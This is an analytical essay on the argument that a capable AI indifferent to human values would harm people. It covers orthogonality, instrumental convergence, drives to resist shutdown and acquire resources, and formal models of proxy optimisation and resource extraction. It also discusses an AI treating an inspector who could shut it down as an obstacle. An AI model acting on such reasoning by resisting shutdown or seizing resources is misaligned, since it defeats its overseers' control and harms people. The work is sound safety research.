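# Why an AI system indifferent to human values would work against human goals

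## The claim, its premises and its terms

AI alignment is the research field that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what the people responsible for them want. Much of the worry behind the field rests on the claim that a very capable AI system indifferent to human welfare would damage human goals while pursuing its own. It would do so even without hostility, because it would use things that people also depend on and disregard their losses.

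The claim is that an AI system indifferent to human values would cause harm. People often confuse this with two stronger claims, that such a system would deliberately work against humanity and that it would kill everyone. Both require extra steps in the argument, so a person can consistently accept the first claim and doubt either of the others.

### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs on five premises:

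1. An AI system can be very capable and still give human welfare no weight.
2. The system chooses its actions by their effect on its goal.
3. Its goal and human goals draw on the same things, such as energy, land and raw materials.
4. The system is capable enough to get its way.
5. Nothing else, such as trade, law or a slight care for people, makes sparing them its best plan.

An old example helps show what each premise contributes. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis (an unproved conjecture that bears on the prime numbers) might consume the Earth to build supercomputers to search for a proof. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites the story from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook.

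Suppose Minsky's machine has a 90% chance of finding a proof if it leaves the power grid to the cities, and a 91% chance if it diverts the grid to its own computers. By premise 2, it diverts the grid. It would do so whether ten million people relied on that electricity or nobody did, because by premise 1 its comparison doesn't include those people. Premise 3 is why the machine has a use for the grid; if it could finish its proof on a laptop, it would need to take much less from anyone. Without premise 4, the operators would shut the machine down after the first blackout, and the harm would stay small. Without premise 5, the machine might still do best by paying for its electricity like any other customer.

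Premise 2 probably deserves more suspicion than it gets. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that many arguments assume that artificial agents have goals and optimise for them, which may not be obvious. A system that mostly imitated its training data or followed fixed rules would fit the premise badly.

The five premises support only the conditional claim that harm would follow if somebody built a system of this kind. A forecast would need further premises, such as those in a longer argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Thorstad sets out. That argument includes the claims that powerful goal-directed systems will become feasible to build by 2070, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that aligned ones will be much harder to make than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.

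### Terms

*Indifference* here means giving an outcome no weight in choosing what to do, neither for it nor against it. (In everyday speech the word can suggest leaving something alone, which is not the meaning here.) Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the idea an exact form. They divide the world into regions and give the agent a utility function, a score for every possible state of the world, that adds up one term per region:

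$$U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + \dots + U_n(s_n)$$

The agent is indifferent to region $i$ when $U_i$ is constant, so that $U_i(s_i) = U_i(s_i')$ for every pair of states the region could be in. If people live in that region, a thriving city and bare rock have the same value. Under *malice*, which is wanting another's harm for its own sake, $U_i$ would increase as the people there suffered more.

An *optimiser* is a system that searches among possible actions for those that score highest on some goal. It doesn't need feelings or a humanlike mind. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong's rough test for whether a system has a goal is whether it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, then making ice cream is one of its goals.

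A *final goal* is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it pursues because it helps with a final goal. Minsky's machine has one final goal, the proof, and getting electricity is an instrumental goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. Philosophers dispute how far it holds. A system's *capability* is how reliably it achieves its goals, how wide a range of situations it can achieve them in, and how much resistance it can overcome.

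A plan can harm people as a *side effect* or because they are an *obstacle* to it. A side effect is a result that contributes nothing to the plan's success, such as the heat that an AI system's data centres put into a river. An obstacle is something whose removal would make the plan more likely to succeed, such as an engineer who can switch the system off. The system has a reason to deal with obstacles but no reason to aim at side effects.

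*Misalignment* is a difference between what a system pursues and what the people responsible for it want it to pursue. One common cause is a *proxy objective*, a stated goal that covers only part of what its designers care about. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and that learned to put a bucket over its head. But misalignment comes in degrees. On the usual definitions, Thorstad observes, even a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned. Total indifference to human welfare is far more extreme, so showing that a system is misaligned does not show that it is indifferent.

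### Four ways of lacking human values

The phrase "lacks human values" covers four different conditions, and a fair amount of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

A system may not know what people value. Armstrong gives the example of a cruise missile's trigger, which nobody expects to block detonation because people will die. Such ignorance can do plenty of damage, but it is hard to reconcile with high capability, because a system that cannot predict what people want will be poor at persuading them, bargaining with them or guessing when they will interfere. It is also a bad description of current language models. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up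 the research. The model answered no and gave the ordinary moral reasons.

Or a system may know what people value and give that knowledge no weight. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) imagines a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. The machine correctly concludes that killing all humans would violate the Ten Commandments, but its reaction is "Yes, but so what", since the commandments have no bearing on Go. Similarly, historians can understand the religious law of a dead empire in detail and have no desire to obey it.

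Giving human values too little weight differs from indifference to them. Thorstad uses the term "catastrophic underweighting" for agents that treat some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than they should. In a related case, which Thorstad calls "rapid swamping", an agent cares about people but values something else so strongly that achievable amounts of it outweigh the loss to them. Finally, a system may hold values opposed to human ones, which is malice or something close to it.

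The argument requires a system that knows what humans value but gives those values no weight. It cannot rest on the system's ignorance of human values, because a more capable system would tend to learn them, and it does not require the system's values to oppose human ones. The argument is harder to apply to a system that gives human values a small positive weight. That weight might be enough to make sparing people the best plan, in which case premise 5 fails, or other goals might outweigh it.

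This also limits what we can conclude from GPT-4o's answer. It is good evidence that the model can identify what is wrong with the tumour plan, but weaker evidence that human welfare affects its choices, since rejecting a plan in a chat window doesn't require the model to give up any other goal.

### Where the claim came from

Minsky's Riemann machine example already contains most of the argument: a machine with a harmless goal needs more computing power and has a planet available to supply it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the better-known paperclip example in 2003, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, mentioned it the same year in a post to the Extropians mailing list.) In one passage, Bostrom argues that a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every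 field, need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". In another passage, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine "starts transforming first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. Bostrom doesn't describe the machine as disliking people in either passage, and he leaves the reader to infer what happens to them.

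The same paper grants that a superintelligence could surpass humans in moral thinking, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning. The paperclip maximiser example therefore does not assume a machine too stupid to understand ethics, although critics have sometimes read it that way.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) started from an even more modest example, a chess-playing robot, and argued that it would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. Without precautions, it would resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) condensed the case for self-protection to the point that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay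 on, because it plays no chess when it is off. With this step, the argument implies that the machine would also resist people, in addition to taking things they need.

Yudkowsky gave an often-quoted summary in the same year, in a book chapter titled "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but that they are made of atoms it can use for something else.

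*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025, takes the argument to its most extreme conclusion, human extinction. It argues that a superintelligence would not care about people but would want the resources they need, and would beat them as reliably as the program Stockfish beats human players at chess. Unlike the paperclip story, the book also makes a claim about likelihood. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that modern machine learning does not let developers specify what goals a superintelligence will pursue, so its goals are very unlikely to match human values. They therefore predict extinction if anyone builds one with current methods, whereas Minsky and Bostrom had described only what a machine might do.

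### Can a very capable system give people no weight?

The usual support for premise 1 is the *orthogonality thesis*. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes along which possible agents can freely vary, so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By "intelligence" he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Someone who takes the word to include good judgement about what is worth pursuing will find the thesis absurd, but they will be rejecting a different thesis. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. The man's indifference to that pain may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

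David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, then learning about human welfare would not by itself make a machine promote it. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. A strong enough standing desire could override any motivation that moral beliefs supplied. A highly intelligent agent might also never acquire the motivating beliefs, or its design might be so alien that it had no clear counterpart to human beliefs and desires.

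Armstrong defends the thesis but concedes that it is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent that had it. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are unworkably complex. He argues that anyone who denies this restricted thesis must believe that there is some goal no efficient real-world algorithm could pursue. They must also believe that a society with a million years, vast resources and every incentive to build such an algorithm would fail, and that neither evolution nor any course of training could produce one. This is very hard to believe about a goal like making paperclips. Premise 1 requires much less than the restricted thesis, because one feasible goal with no term for human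 welfare is enough.

Waser (2008), in *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*, took the opposite view. Ethics, on this account, is "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior". An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many different starting points, so the claim is that intelligent agents with quite different goals would drift towards ethical conduct. Waser's reason, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares report it, is that cooperation, collaboration and trade are convergent instrumental goals too, useful for almost any purpose in the way that survival is. (Waser did not conclude that people could relax. The paper's abstract opens by calling intelligent machines a risk to human freedom and existence unless people take adequate precautions.)

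An agent that cooperates because it benefits from cooperating still has the final goal it started with. Armstrong notes that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once cooperation no longer served its purpose. Waser's point therefore bears on premise 5 more than on premise 1. An indifferent machine might have a reason to treat people well for as long as it benefited from doing so, but this does not show that the machine would come to care about them.

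A later objection does challenge premise 1. The philosophers Müller and Cannon argued in 2021 that a superintelligence, by definition, exceeds humans in virtually every domain of interest, including ethical reasoning. By their argument, it would therefore conclude that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and would revise its goal.

Häggström replies that the machine would judge the revision by the goal it has while deliberating, which is still paperclips. When it considers switching to, say, preserving ecosystems, it compares how many paperclips each choice would lead to, and keeping its current goal nearly always leads to more. There are unusual exceptions. If a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip in reach unless the maximiser rewrote its goal, and promised a protected heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it did, the maximiser would comply because that would lead to more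 paperclips. On this view, an agent can understand a value completely without being motivated to act on it.

Häggström admits that there is "a bit of circularity" in one of his replies. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its narrow view and recognise a worthier goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would have shown that paperclips were never its final goal. This answer assumes that stable final goals of this sort are possible, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

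According to Häggström, the objection succeeds only if moral truths exist independently of anyone's goals (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them (cognitivism, in the sense used here), and any such agent that learns them must act on them (internalism). Philosophers contest all three premises. Häggström doubts that they all hold but does not give that a probability of zero, which seems right. Bostrom adds that the thesis might be true even if some moral facts are intrinsically motivating, since an agent could be excellent at means-ends reasoning and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those facts fully. Häggström also points out that people might not be safe even if all three premises held. If the true morality required maximising pleasure, a machine that obeyed it might replace human brains with some arrangement of matter that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

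Premise 1 looks strong as a claim about what is possible. How likely developers are to build an indifferent system is a much more open question, and the orthogonality thesis does little to answer it. Bostrom thought it probably easier, technically, to build a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. That is a natural expectation if engineers have to write the goal by hand. Thorstad objects that, given how much moral understanding language models already have, nobody should assume future systems will get their goals that way. A system can understand human values without giving them any weight, so the objection does not settle the matter, but it removes one reason to expect indifference by default. Armstrong expects the builders of the first such systems to aim for a narrow range of possible goals anyway. He takes the thesis only as a warning that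 high intelligence will not guarantee good goals, so designers will have to work to put them there.

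## Why giving people no weight is not leaving them alone

An agent that gives people no weight has no reason to want them hurt, but it also has no reason to give up resources for their sake. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute to Frank Tipler the view that resources are abundant enough for powerful agents to leave humanity alone. Even then, an agent that left people alone would give up whatever it could have done with the resources they use. The land under a city could hold solar panels, and the river beside it could cool a data centre.

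This is the role of premise 3, that the agent's goal and human goals draw on the same things. Two formal models show fairly precisely what conditions the premise requires and where it fails.

### An objective with something missing

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can change the world only through a robot. A state of the world, $s$, is a list of $L$ numbers called attributes, one for each thing the person cares about. The person's utility, $U$, rises whenever any attribute rises. The attributes cannot all increase without limit, which the model expresses as a single constraint, $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value, $b_i$.

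The robot gets a proxy objective $\tilde{U}$ that depends on only some of the attributes, so it is indifferent to the others. It gradually moves the world through feasible states and, in the long run, raises the proxy as high as possible. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot works.

The paper's example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include revenue and engagement quality in the objective and leave out the other two.

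By Theorem 1, if the process settles at some state $s^*$, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. Suppose instead that an omitted attribute $k$ is still above its floor at $s^*$. The robot can lower $k$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, which loosens the constraint enough to raise some attribute $j$ in the proxy by a small amount $\delta$. The new state is feasible and scores higher on the proxy, so an optimiser cannot settle at $s^*$.

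This proof doesn't depend on how much the robot gains. The robot would reduce community well-being to its minimum for a tiny increase in revenue, provided that it had no easier way left to free resources. The proof does need the shared constraint, because if well-being drew on a separate budget that nothing else could use, lowering it would free nothing for revenue and the second step would fail.

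### The same optimiser helps and then harms

In the recommender example, the person's utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100:

$$U = s_A + s_B + s_C + s_D, \qquad s_A^2 + s_B^2 + s_C^2 + s_D^2 \le 100$$

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot how utility rises and then falls as the robot optimises. The numbers below come from applying the paper's constraint to a starting point chosen for illustration, and do not appear in the paper. They assume that no attribute can fall below 0, because past that point an attribute's square rises as the attribute falls, and the constraint would stop making sense.

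The system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement quality but plenty of diversity and well-being. The robot maximises only revenue and engagement quality. In this simplified example, it raises those two equally and lowers the other two equally.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy (A + B) | Total human utility | Loss in C + D per extra unit of proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 | 0.14 |
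| (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40) | 6 | 18.8 | 0.47 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.5 | 1.6 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 | 7 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 | no limit |

The robot behaves the same way in every row, and only the rate of exchange changes. At the start, an extra unit of the proxy takes away a seventh of a unit of diversity and well-being, which anyone would accept. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the gain equals the loss. By (7, 7, 1, 1), the person is back at 16, but the robot continues. Its last improvement raises the proxy by about 1% and reduces the other two attributes to zero.

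Someone who evaluated this system at the halfway point would correctly find that it had made people 25% better off, but would have no evidence from this about whether the objective was complete. Under this model, we should expect good results from a moderately capable optimiser even when its objective omits something important.

The final loss is mild, from 16 to 14.1, because the example lets revenue make up for lost well-being. If people needed all four attributes, so that utility was the product of the attributes instead of the sum, the same path would raise utility from 49 to 625 and then lower it to zero. (Once one factor is zero, raising the others no longer increases the product, so this variant falls slightly outside the paper's assumptions.) The harm also depends on which attribute is driven to its minimum, since a website with little content diversity is only dull, while people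 without breathable air die.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 1 does not establish how much people lose, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the end state may not even be bad. Their Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which it is arbitrarily bad. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must have a low enough minimum value. For any level of utility $u$, there is a minimum low enough to guarantee that optimisation eventually reduces the person's utility to $u$ or below. This holds for every incomplete proxy that rises with each attribute it includes, whatever method the robot uses.

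The proof extends the trade from Theorem 1. By the first condition, the feasible states that give the person at least $u$ form a compact (closed and bounded) set, so one of them scores highest on the proxy. But the robot can improve on that score by taking a little more from an omitted attribute, as long as the floor allows it. The new state scores higher than every state in the set, so it must give the person less than $u$.

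The first condition can fail. Suppose two attributes can add up to at most 10, and the person's utility is their sum. The robot can then convert all of one into the other without making the person worse off. The person is harmed only if the trades get worse as they go on.

The paper measures this with sensitivity, the utility from a little more of an attribute divided by how much of the constraint it uses up. The first condition holds if sensitivity falls towards zero as each attribute grows, provided that utility and the constraint are each a sum of one term per attribute, and that the amount of the constraint used by each extra unit of an attribute stays above some fixed positive number. In the recommender example, sensitivity is $1/(2s)$, so it starts at 1/2 for revenue and 1/14 for diversity, which is why the robot's first trades are so good. Diminishing returns of this kind are common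 in what people want, so the condition seems to me a reasonable assumption about many goods, if not all of them.

 *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives an empirical parallel.

The survey, published in 2026, cites work by Gao and colleagues on reward models, which are trained to stand in for human ratings. They found that the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward grows along predictable curves as optimisation gets stronger.

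Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. The first is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, but the robot must avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it. The second is to let the person revise the objective or switch the robot off at regular intervals. In the worked example, the person would step in at (5, 5, 5, 5). If the robot may waste resources, only switching it off immediately comes with a guarantee. If it never wastes any, the person can keep gaining by always naming the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the time. The second remedy works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not interfere with their ability to change its objective.

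### Objectives that mention everything

Listing every attribute might not solve this problem, because an objective could mention everything people care about and still weigh those things against each other too simply. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, studies when maximising a proxy does harm, and criticises the model for considering only proxies that omit something.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study that case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Their agent's objective rises with every attribute that people value, but it may trade the attributes off at different rates than people would. They look at the Pareto frontier, the states in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. An objective of this kind can drive human value down to $\eta$ if and only if some state on the frontier is worth only $\eta$ to people. Their example is a restaurant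 agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some weightings, its best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

The same thing can happen to the recommender. If its objective includes all four attributes but weights revenue and engagement quality ten times as heavily as the other two, its highest-scoring state is about (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70). People get 15.5 there, slightly less than the 16 they started with. With a weighting of two to one, they would get 19.0, so moderate errors can be harmless.

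These results concern which objectives exist, and Cross and colleagues say clearly that they have not shown harmful ones to be likely. In another of their models, training guarantees that the agent's objective agrees closely with human values almost everywhere. A catastrophic objective can still pass if it matches human values except for a thin spike at the worst possible state. They admit that such an objective is not particularly natural. Estimating its probability would require knowing which objectives training tends to produce, which their model does not include.

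### A universe of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask more directly what an agent will do in the place where people live if the state of that place doesn't affect the agent's score.

At each step the agent has a pool of resources, which can include energy, matter, machines and techniques, and it allots some of them to each region of its universe. The resources a region receives determine what the agent can do there, and its actions may use resources up or produce more. Regions affect one another only through this pool. The agent picks the plan whose final state scores highest. An indifferent agent acts in $h$, the region where people live, only to get resources for use elsewhere.

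The key idea is a *cheap lunch*, a plan for one region that may need resources to start but eventually produces more than it uses. The paper's example is building solar panels, which eventually return more energy than it took to make them. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

Lemma 1 shows that an indifferent agent loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch. Given any plan that produces no resources in $h$, the agent can add a cheap lunch there that uses only resources the plan left idle. It can still do everything it planned outside $h$, because its resource pool is never smaller than it would have been. What happens inside $h$ may change drastically, but the agent's score for $h$ is constant, so its total score stays the same.

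It follows that if a cheap lunch in $h$ is compatible with some optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from $h$. This first theorem is weak because leaving $h$ alone might be equally good, and nothing in the model would then favor either plan.

The second theorem breaks it. Let $u$ be the best score the agent can get outside $h$ without any new resources from $h$. Suppose a cheap lunch in $h$ would pay for a plan that scores more than $u$. Then every optimal plan takes resources from $h$, because any plan that doesn't is stuck at $u$ or below. The third theorem extends this to an agent that gives $h$ some weight. Let $\Delta u_h$ be the most that the state of $h$ can change the agent's score. The conclusion still holds if

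$$U_{\text{with resources from } h} > u + \Delta u_h$$

The theorems show only that an optimal plan includes some action in $h$ that produces resources, and a single solar panel in an empty desert would count. To show that an agent would take nearly everything, the paper uses a more specific model, the Bit Universe.

### Burning bits

Each region of the Bit Universe is a row of $m$ bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, but this permanently turns the bit into an X. It can spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The agent gives each region a weight and maximises the weighted number of 1s.

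Suppose there are two regions of four bits (the numbers are illustrative and not from the paper). People live in $h$, which reads 1010, and they like it that way. The agent gives weight only to the other region, which reads 0000. If it leaves $h$ alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to set the other two to 1, ending with 11XX and a score of 2. If it burns all four bits in $h$, it can set its whole region to 1111 and score 4. The pattern that people liked is then gone, though destroying it did not itself add to the score.

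Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that if the other regions start with at least $m$ zeros, every optimal plan burns all the bits in $h$, or all but one. The condition ensures that the agent has enough use for the energy. If the other region in the example had started as 1110, the agent would have needed only one unit, and would have had no reason to burn or preserve the rest of $h$.

Giving $h$ a positive weight does not make it safe. Each 1 in $h$ then raises the agent's score, and every optimal plan leaves at most one 0 there. People who liked 1010 might get 1111, or a mixture of 1s and Xs. A higher weight doesn't ensure that the agent burns a region's bits last. A bit that is currently 0 adds nothing to the score, so the agent may burn it and spare a 1 in a region with a lower weight.

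An agent can therefore damage a region it values, either by putting the region's resources to better use elsewhere or by improving the region by a standard that people don't share. The paper argues that the second outcome is likely in reality because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems do not support this extra claim, and that seems correct. For example, a Bit Universe agent that wanted the pattern 1010 would serve the people in $h$ very well.

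### When the agent would leave people alone

On this model, an indifferent agent has no incentive to touch $h$ if extraction uses more resources than it yields, or if the agent has no use for what it would gain. Trade may also be the most efficient way for it to get resources from people. If none of these conditions holds, the agent takes what it can.

The argument thus assumes that extracting resources uses up little or nothing, and how well this holds depends on the resource. People leave most of the gold dissolved in seawater alone, for example, because extracting it would cost more than it is worth, not because they care about the sea. People who defended themselves would also make extraction use up more resources. For the Earth's surface, Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the assumption is safe. They cite estimates that each square metre of land receives about $10^7$ joules of sunlight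 a day, and that the living matter on it holds about $10^8$ joules of chemical energy. The living matter therefore holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, so an agent planning over years would gain far more from the land than from what grows on it.

They reply to Tipler that it doesn't matter how much more energy there is elsewhere. Asteroids might be a better place for solar panels, but an agent that can always use more resources has a reason to take both the asteroids and the Earth. To show that it would spare the Earth, one has to show that stripping the Earth as well would use more resources than it yielded. That looks right for an agent that can always use more and has plenty of time. The agent in the model does have plenty of time, since only the final state counts towards its score and delay carries no penalty.

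Thorstad grants most of this and finds it unsurprising. People who care nothing for coffee beans grind them up every morning, and nobody needed a theorem to predict it. His complaint is that the argument from power-seeking is meant to cover a wide variety of agents, including some that do care about humanity. For those agents, the results depend on the weight of the human region, which the model takes as given. He thinks that designers would naturally make that weight large, and that it would be a simple matter to do so. The agent would then move resources *into* the region where people live. (Most later theorems of this kind, Thorstad notes, build on a different model, by Alexander Turner and colleagues.)

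The objection counts against a forecast that AI systems will strip the Earth, but not against the conditional claim about indifferent systems, which is all that premise 3 has to support. "Simple" may also be too strong. Setting one number is simple in the Bit Universe, where a region's contents are a row of bits. In a real system, the designers would also have to specify which states of the region are good, and that is where the recommender went wrong.

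### Goals that can be finished

Both models assume an agent that can always use more resources. A bounded goal, which has a maximum possible score, might seem to solve the problem. Thorstad includes bounded utilities and risk aversion among the features that could make an agent less willing to take resources from one region to use in another.

Bounding the score is not enough for an indifferent agent. Replacing the recommender's objective $A + B$ with $1 - e^{-(A+B)}$, which never reaches 1, leaves its ranking of states unchanged, so it still ends in the same state, with diversity and well-being at zero. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems already apply to bounded scores, because the universe in their model is finite and every utility function in it has a maximum.

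A goal that the agent can finish helps more. Suppose the recommender's score stops rising once $A + B$ reaches 10. The robot can get there at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best state for people, and then it has no reason to continue. But it also has no reason to stop there, since (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) now has the same score. If the designers set the limit at 14 instead, people end up with at most 16, which is what they started with. Choosing a good limit takes some knowledge of where the peak is, and designers who don't know what they have omitted will struggle to find it.

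Uncertainty makes goals harder to finish. Minsky's machine needed only one proof, but it diverted the power grid to raise its chance of success by one percentage point. An agent that is never quite certain of success can often become a little more certain by using more resources. The possible gain shrinks as success becomes more likely, and at 99.9% it is at most a thousandth of the value of success. A strictly indifferent agent would still take from people for that gain, but a fairly small weight on people could outweigh it. So a bounded goal probably protects people better when the agent cares about them slightly than when it doesn't care at all.

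Another approach is to change how the agent chooses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention Herbert Simon's *satisficing*, in which an agent accepts any plan that passes a threshold. They doubt that this is safe, because a plan to build a powerful maximiser to do the job would pass almost any threshold. Cross and colleagues point to *quantilizers*, which pick an action from the top fraction of the options rather than always picking the best one. A quantilizer can be useful without pushing the world to the extreme states where the harm occurs in these models.

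### Perfect planners and sealed regions

The agent in the regional model considers every feasible plan and picks the best. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this amounts to near-omniscience, and that their results may not reveal much about which plans a real algorithm would find. They claim that a sufficiently powerful system that approximates this maximising would be very likely to strip a region of its resources if it could work out how. This claim concerns the system's incentive and doesn't establish how often a limited system would act on it.

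Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study how the effects of pursuing a fixed objective defined over outcomes depend on an agent's capability. They contrast a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless, with a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective and rearranges the world to suit it. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, but highly capable optimisation is catastrophic unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. They also prove that limiting capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes, so value rises and then falls as capability increases, as in the recommender example.

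The independence of the regions is just as unrealistic, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede, but it is less clear which way the error goes. An agent that worked only in the next valley could still warm the river and foul the air, so treating regions as sealed understates the harm from side effects. It also prevents people from acting outside $h$, where they could otherwise sabotage the agent's machines or offer it help in exchange for being left alone. The paper says that the model can include other agents only if the planner is assumed to have some general way of predicting what they will do.

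### What a simple model can test

*Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, a blog post that explains the regional model, states that the paper proved instrumental convergence. A reader objected that instrumental convergence is a hypothesis about the world, not a mathematical fact. The reader said that one can instead write down toy models in which something like it happens, then ask how sensitive the result is to the details and how relevant the model is to reality. The post's author agreed. The reader still expected the result to hold across a wide class of toy models and to matter in practice.

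In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They call it "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, and ask what a model would have to contain before anyone could use it to test the argument for it.

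They compare this to a dispute in which Alice has aimed a rocket at the Moon and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot settle their disagreement, however rigorous it is. A useful model can be wrong about many things, but it has to include whatever the disagreement depends on.

The argument for extinction has four steps, and each one adds a requirement:

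- People cannot specify their values perfectly, because concepts like "happy" or "alive" are hard to ground in physics. So a model can't take such concepts as basic ingredients. A model in which the agent has two actions labelled "help" and "harm" would be useless.
- A misspecified goal gives the agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since almost anything can serve as a resource. So the agent must be able to take apart nearly everything in the model.
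- Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. So some outcome in the model has to represent extinction.
- Restrictions would fail against a powerful enough agent. It might act through people, copy itself, dismantle the restrictions or do something that nobody foresaw. So the model must allow at least one of these.

Kovarik and colleagues add two general requirements. The builders of the model must at least have tried to make it accurate, and, for a rigorous result, experts must be able to find near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal. Some variants of poker meet this last requirement, which is the only one the real world fails. Every item on the list makes a model harder to solve, so any model rich enough to test the argument may be too complex to analyse. Experiments may not help either, because the relevant ones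 could require building the systems whose danger is in question. Current scientific methods might therefore be unable to show whether the risk is real.

Neither of the models above is an adequate test of the extinction argument. In the recommender example, "community well-being" is one of the coordinates, so the difficulty of defining it never arises. In the regional model, the agent can take things apart, but people are only a label on region $h$, and the agent is outside the universe it acts on, so nobody could dismantle it or switch it off.

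That is a good reason not to cite either model as evidence that AI would kill everyone. Premise 3 is a much narrower claim. It depends on a shared resource and an objective that ignores some of the resource's uses, and both models contain these. Kovarik and colleagues allow for this kind of use, suggesting that researchers might split the question into parts and study each with a manageable model. However, neither model includes objections from people, such as those in region $h$. Kovarik and colleagues observe that people would probably object to many disruptions they could survive, and that this might give the agent a reason to act against them first.

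## From side effect to deliberate opposition

A chess program picks the moves most likely to make its opponent lose. It does this without any dislike for the opponent, only because the two sides cannot both win. An indifferent AI system could come to oppose people in the same way, but it could also harm them greatly without opposing them.

### Three kinds of harm from one data centre

Suppose an AI system runs a data centre, gives human welfare no weight and aims to keep computing for as long as it can. It burns gas for electricity, and the exhaust makes bystanders in the next town ill. It also cools its machines with water from a reservoir that local farmers depend on, and their crops fail. The farmers suffer because the system has a use for something they need. Finally, a county inspector is an obstacle to the system's plan because she has the authority to close the site.

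The amount of harm does not separate these cases, since the exhaust might kill more people than anything the system did to the inspector. Two questions separate them better:

| Who is at risk | Would the plan still succeed if they were unharmed? | Would the system spend effort to make them fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Townspeople downwind | Yes | No |
| Farmers who share the reservoir | Yes, provided the system still got its water | No |
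| Inspector who can close the site | Only if something else prevented the closure | Yes |

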